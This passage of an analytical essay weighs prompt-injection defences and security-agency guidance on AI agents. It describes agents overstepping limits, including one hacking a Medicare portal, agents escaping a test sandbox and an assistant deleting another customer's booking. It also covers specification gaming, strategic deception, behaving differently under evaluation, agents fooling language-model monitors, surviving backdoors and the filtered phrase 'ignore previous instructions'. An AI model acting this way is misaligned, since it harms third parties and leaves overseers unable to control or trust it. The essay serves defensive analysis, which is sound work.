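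Newer designs may enforce such boundaries with less loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) describes a harness that labels every piece of data and carries the label through each computation. On simulated banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Garby and Gordon report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on these tasks, while their own agent, with its protections always on, did about as well as CaMeL without the checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues for measuring autonomy as well as completed tasks, since an agent that keeps stopping to ask for permission saves its user little work.

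In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Their patterns therefore restrict what an agent can do, which makes them better suited to agents with one well-defined job than to agents meant to do a wide range of work.

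Outside controls can also fail if they were designed for human users. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP. Fogel said lists of pre-approved commands had made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. In other cases, an agent's own output had changed the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent.

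### What the NCSC advises

David C's simplest design rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule comes from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a bank's assistant that reads a payment reference written by a stranger should be able to do only what the stranger could, which doesn't include sending the customer's money. The rule is harder to apply when a prompt contains text by several people. The cautious choice is to give the model only the privileges they all share, but an assistant that reads email from strangers could then do very little.

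David C also recommends deterministic safeguards, which are rules that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model outputs. In 2023, Martin R similarly suggested putting a rules-based system on top of the model to stop it taking damaging actions. For example, the bank's payment software could refuse any transfer to a new payee until the customer had telephoned. David C says that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

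Organisations should also keep logs detailed enough to reveal suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, as the automated attacker did over hundreds of rounds, and a series of failed tool calls may expose them early. Logging helps less against someone who has already perfected the attack on a copy of the system.

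David C is wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it.

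## What the official positions imply for confidence in AI safeguards

David C leaves each organisation to judge which tasks are too risky for a language model. In their joint guidance on agents, however, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its five partner agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

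Taken literally, the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and away from sensitive material rules out much of what companies sell them to do, such as paying bills or reading a lawyer's email. The agencies know that some deployments already go further, because they begin by noting that organisations increasingly use agents in critical infrastructure and defence. Some of their later advice, such as requiring a person to approve high-impact actions, would be unnecessary if every agent did only harmless work. The limit makes most sense as a starting point, because the agencies want organisations to widen an agent's access in stages, and to assume that it may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

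### How small failure rates add up

One reason for this caution is that a defence can work almost every time and still fail sooner or later. Suppose that each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

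1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance for each attempt. After 500 attempts it is over 99%. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%. That is a real obstacle for someone typing by hand, but not for an automated attacker.

Attempts on real systems are rarely independent. If one bank in 100 has a badly configured assistant that every attack defeats, and no attack works on the other 99, the average success rate is again 1%. But someone who attacks one randomly chosen bank 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, because the attempts will either all succeed or all fail. An attacker who adjusts after each failure, however, can do better than the formula suggests, and an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

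Detection can change the odds more than a better filter does. Suppose the bank notices each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the attacker for good. However long the attacker persists, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 1% and d at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%. If the attacker can open ten accounts and start over with each, it rises to about 62%. Monitoring is therefore most useful where new identities are hard to get.

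### From attacks to safeguards

The official statements can support a broader argument about AI safeguards:

1. No known AI defence stops every attack.
2. Refusal training and filters are AI defences.
3. So nobody should believe a claim that a model's safeguards against misuse are complete.
4. So attempts to align AI will fail too.

The conclusion about misuse is sound. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences in their tests, which supports it, and the theorem on triggering prompts also supports it if its assumptions hold. Designs such as CaMeL don't change this, because containment does little when the answer itself is harmful. The only complete way to prevent a model from explaining to the public how to make a pathogen may be to ensure that the model lacks that information or that the public can't use the model.

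An incomplete safeguard can still be strong, though. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system they had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Two models are too few to establish an industry trend, but the comparison does show that developers can make safeguards take about forty times as long to defeat without making them complete. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to defeat would deter many amateurs, but not a well-funded group.

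Developers say much the same about prompt injection. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time with its newest defences, and that this was still a meaningful risk. A month later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. These admissions are somewhat more credible because both companies would benefit from saying the opposite. To judge Anthropic's defences, a buyer would need to know what the 1% measures. If 1% of single attempts succeed, a persistent attacker will probably get through. The defence is much better if attackers who made many attempts eventually succeeded in only 1% of cases.

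In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the NCSC and AISI also discussed borrowing a practice from software security to deal with ways past AI safeguards. Outsiders would report these bypasses, sometimes for a reward, so that the developer could fix them. Such a programme makes sense only if the developer expects people to keep finding bypasses and thinks closing them is worthwhile. It may work less well than it does for software, because a patch usually removes a software bug, whereas a model trained to refuse one jailbreak may accept a reworded version.

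### Why an insecure model need not be misaligned

Inferring failed alignment from weak safeguards is much harder to justify, and NIST's report alone can't justify it because it covers only failures caused by an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues list "misaligned outputs" among the attacks, but only as one way an attacker can damage a system's integrity. They write that resistance to attack may play an important role in AI safety, but that adversarial machine learning is "neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of" safety or any other desired property.

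A system can have either property without the other. An agent that never followed a hidden instruction could still do its own job in a harmful way. David C's recruitment model could score every honest CV as the recruiter intended and still follow an instruction hidden in a dishonest one.

An attacker looks for the rare input that makes a model misbehave, while ordinary users find it only by chance. If a model behaves badly on one prompt in a billion, a skilled attacker might find such a prompt in an afternoon, but a million ordinary prompts would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. A billion ordinary prompts would have a 63% chance, so very heavy use can trigger the failure without an attacker. Most such accidents would do little damage, because nobody would have chosen the moment or the target.

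The conclusion that alignment will fail requires a further premise. One possibility is that a capable model would itself look for weaknesses, acting as an attacker inside the system. Another is that a single failure could be irreversible. A third is that developers can't tell a misaligned model from an aligned one. The agencies' statements about misbehaviour are relevant to all three.

### What the agencies say about misbehaviour without an attacker

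The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is broader than NIST's report because it covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as attacks on it. One such risk is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts.

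The six security agencies also write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which means giving false information or hiding their abilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability it found instead of reporting it. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies put the word "awareness" in quotation marks when they discuss this, and their explanation is fairly mundane. Designers optimise agents for performance on key tests, and the agents adapt to those tests. The passage shows that the agencies take such behaviour seriously, but it names no experiments and doesn't indicate how common the behaviour is.

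ASD has since applied this advice to real incidents. Commenting in July on the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that the test, run with safeguards off, did not reflect normal conditions of use. But it still listed "unintended or deceptive behaviour" among the risks of agents, and advised organisations to support agents with "strong model alignment, safety testing and cyber security controls". This advice suggests that ASD does not think alignment is bound to fail. It treats alignment as one of several layers of protection, none of which has to be perfect.

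In August the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) classed the case of the gym-booking assistant as goal misalignment and specification gaming. The user had not explicitly approved removing another customer from the waiting list, and the assistant could not reverse the removal. ASD said that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and the ability to exploit software flaws make such behaviour more likely. An attack on a gym's computers can now come from a customer who only wants a place in a class. ASD also told businesses with online services to consider that agents might find and exploit flaws in those services at speed and scale.

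The Australian Signals Directorate includes AI misalignment among its ordinary security warnings. Its alert on the subject comes with advice on reducing the risk to Australian organisations.

### Whether a capable model would look for weaknesses itself

The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for an inside attacker, because OpenAI had given its models a hacking test. An incident at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is better evidence because the task had nothing to do with hacking.

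Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to OpenAI, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

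Cory Alpert, a researcher on AI and democracy, wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that the model had acted "of its own volition", which goes further than the evidence. Nobody appears to have ordered the break-in, but the agent was trying to complete a task someone had given it. The same is true of the Hugging Face test and the gym booking. None of these incidents shows a model with aims of its own, or one that tried to weaken its developer's control.

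The premise may also hold in less dramatic cases. An agent that treats a password page as an obstacle to its research might treat a monitor or an approval step the same way. Alpert also describes how, in August, Anthropic caught its own agents attacking another organisation's infrastructure. The attacks continued for hours after Anthropic's logs showed that the target was out of bounds. Such cases make it reasonable to expect that some agents will look for ways around restrictions, at least when their safeguards are weak or switched off.

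It is harder to say how often this happens. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even if such behaviour is very rare, a company that carries out billions of runs should expect some incidents, and it may learn of them late. OpenAI had documented the break-in internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

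A model that looked for weaknesses would have to defeat the controls around it rather than jailbreak itself, and the official admissions apply to some of those controls. If another language model monitors an agent, the agent could write text that the monitor mistakes for an instruction. This is a problem for some of the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which recommends using a second agent to check new tasks against policy and redundant agents to check each other's outputs. Two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistakes.

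Besides these checks, the agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems, logs that agents can't alter, and regular tests of whether an agent can get past its guardrails, its monitors and the people who approve its actions. An agent can't get past access controls in ordinary software by persuasion, but those controls can have flaws, and one such flaw helped OpenAI's models get out of their test environment. The Australian Signals Directorate's November guidance covers tests where developers may have weakened or removed a model's safeguards. In case containment fails, it advises testers to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

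### Whether one failure could be final

An agent with even a small chance of serious failure on each task will probably fail seriously at some point if it does enough tasks. If the organisation can repair the damage, it can also learn from the failure and lower the failure rate. But a good average record offers little reassurance when the damage would be permanent, because the organisation couldn't undo it and try again.

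Some failures already do small but permanent harm, as when the gym's other customer lost a place on the waiting list. An agent could also delete the only copy of a record, or publish information that nobody can take back. People who fear an AI catastrophe usually mean something much larger, such as a system that permanently escapes human control. Even a very low failure rate might be too high if a failure could lead to that.

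The incidents the agencies have discussed were far less serious than that. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Designers can also make failures less likely to be permanent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend providing ways to return a system to an earlier state and requiring human approval before any action that is hard to reverse. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

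These measures work if the designers know which actions are irreversible and the agent can't get around the approval step. The fear of an irreversible failure is therefore most convincing if a model would look for weaknesses. A careless agent would usually stop when it needed approval, but an agent that looked for weaknesses could try to get around the approval step. The agencies' limit on sensitive tasks offers some protection in both cases, because it keeps the agent away from systems where a mistake would be permanent.

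### Whether anyone could tell

The joint guidance gives some support to the remaining premise, that developers can't check whether a model is aligned. According to the agencies, many methods of evaluating agent security can give different results after minor changes in wording, vary from one scenario to another and capture only part of real use. They say these gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If agents also behave better during evaluation, a misaligned one might pass.

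Vassilev and colleagues report that a backdoor an attacker plants by poisoning a model can survive safety training. If training can fail to remove a behaviour that someone planted, it might also fail to remove one that arose by accident. But because someone planted these backdoors on purpose, they don't show that models tend to develop hidden aims by themselves.

Tests that can't verify whether a model is aligned don't support a developer's claim that it is safe or a critic's claim that it will fail. Better evidence could come from watching agents in ordinary use, where they are less likely to behave as if they were being tested. The agencies recommend comparing what an agent says it intends to do with what it does. They also warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that long, repetitive logs make important signals hard to find.
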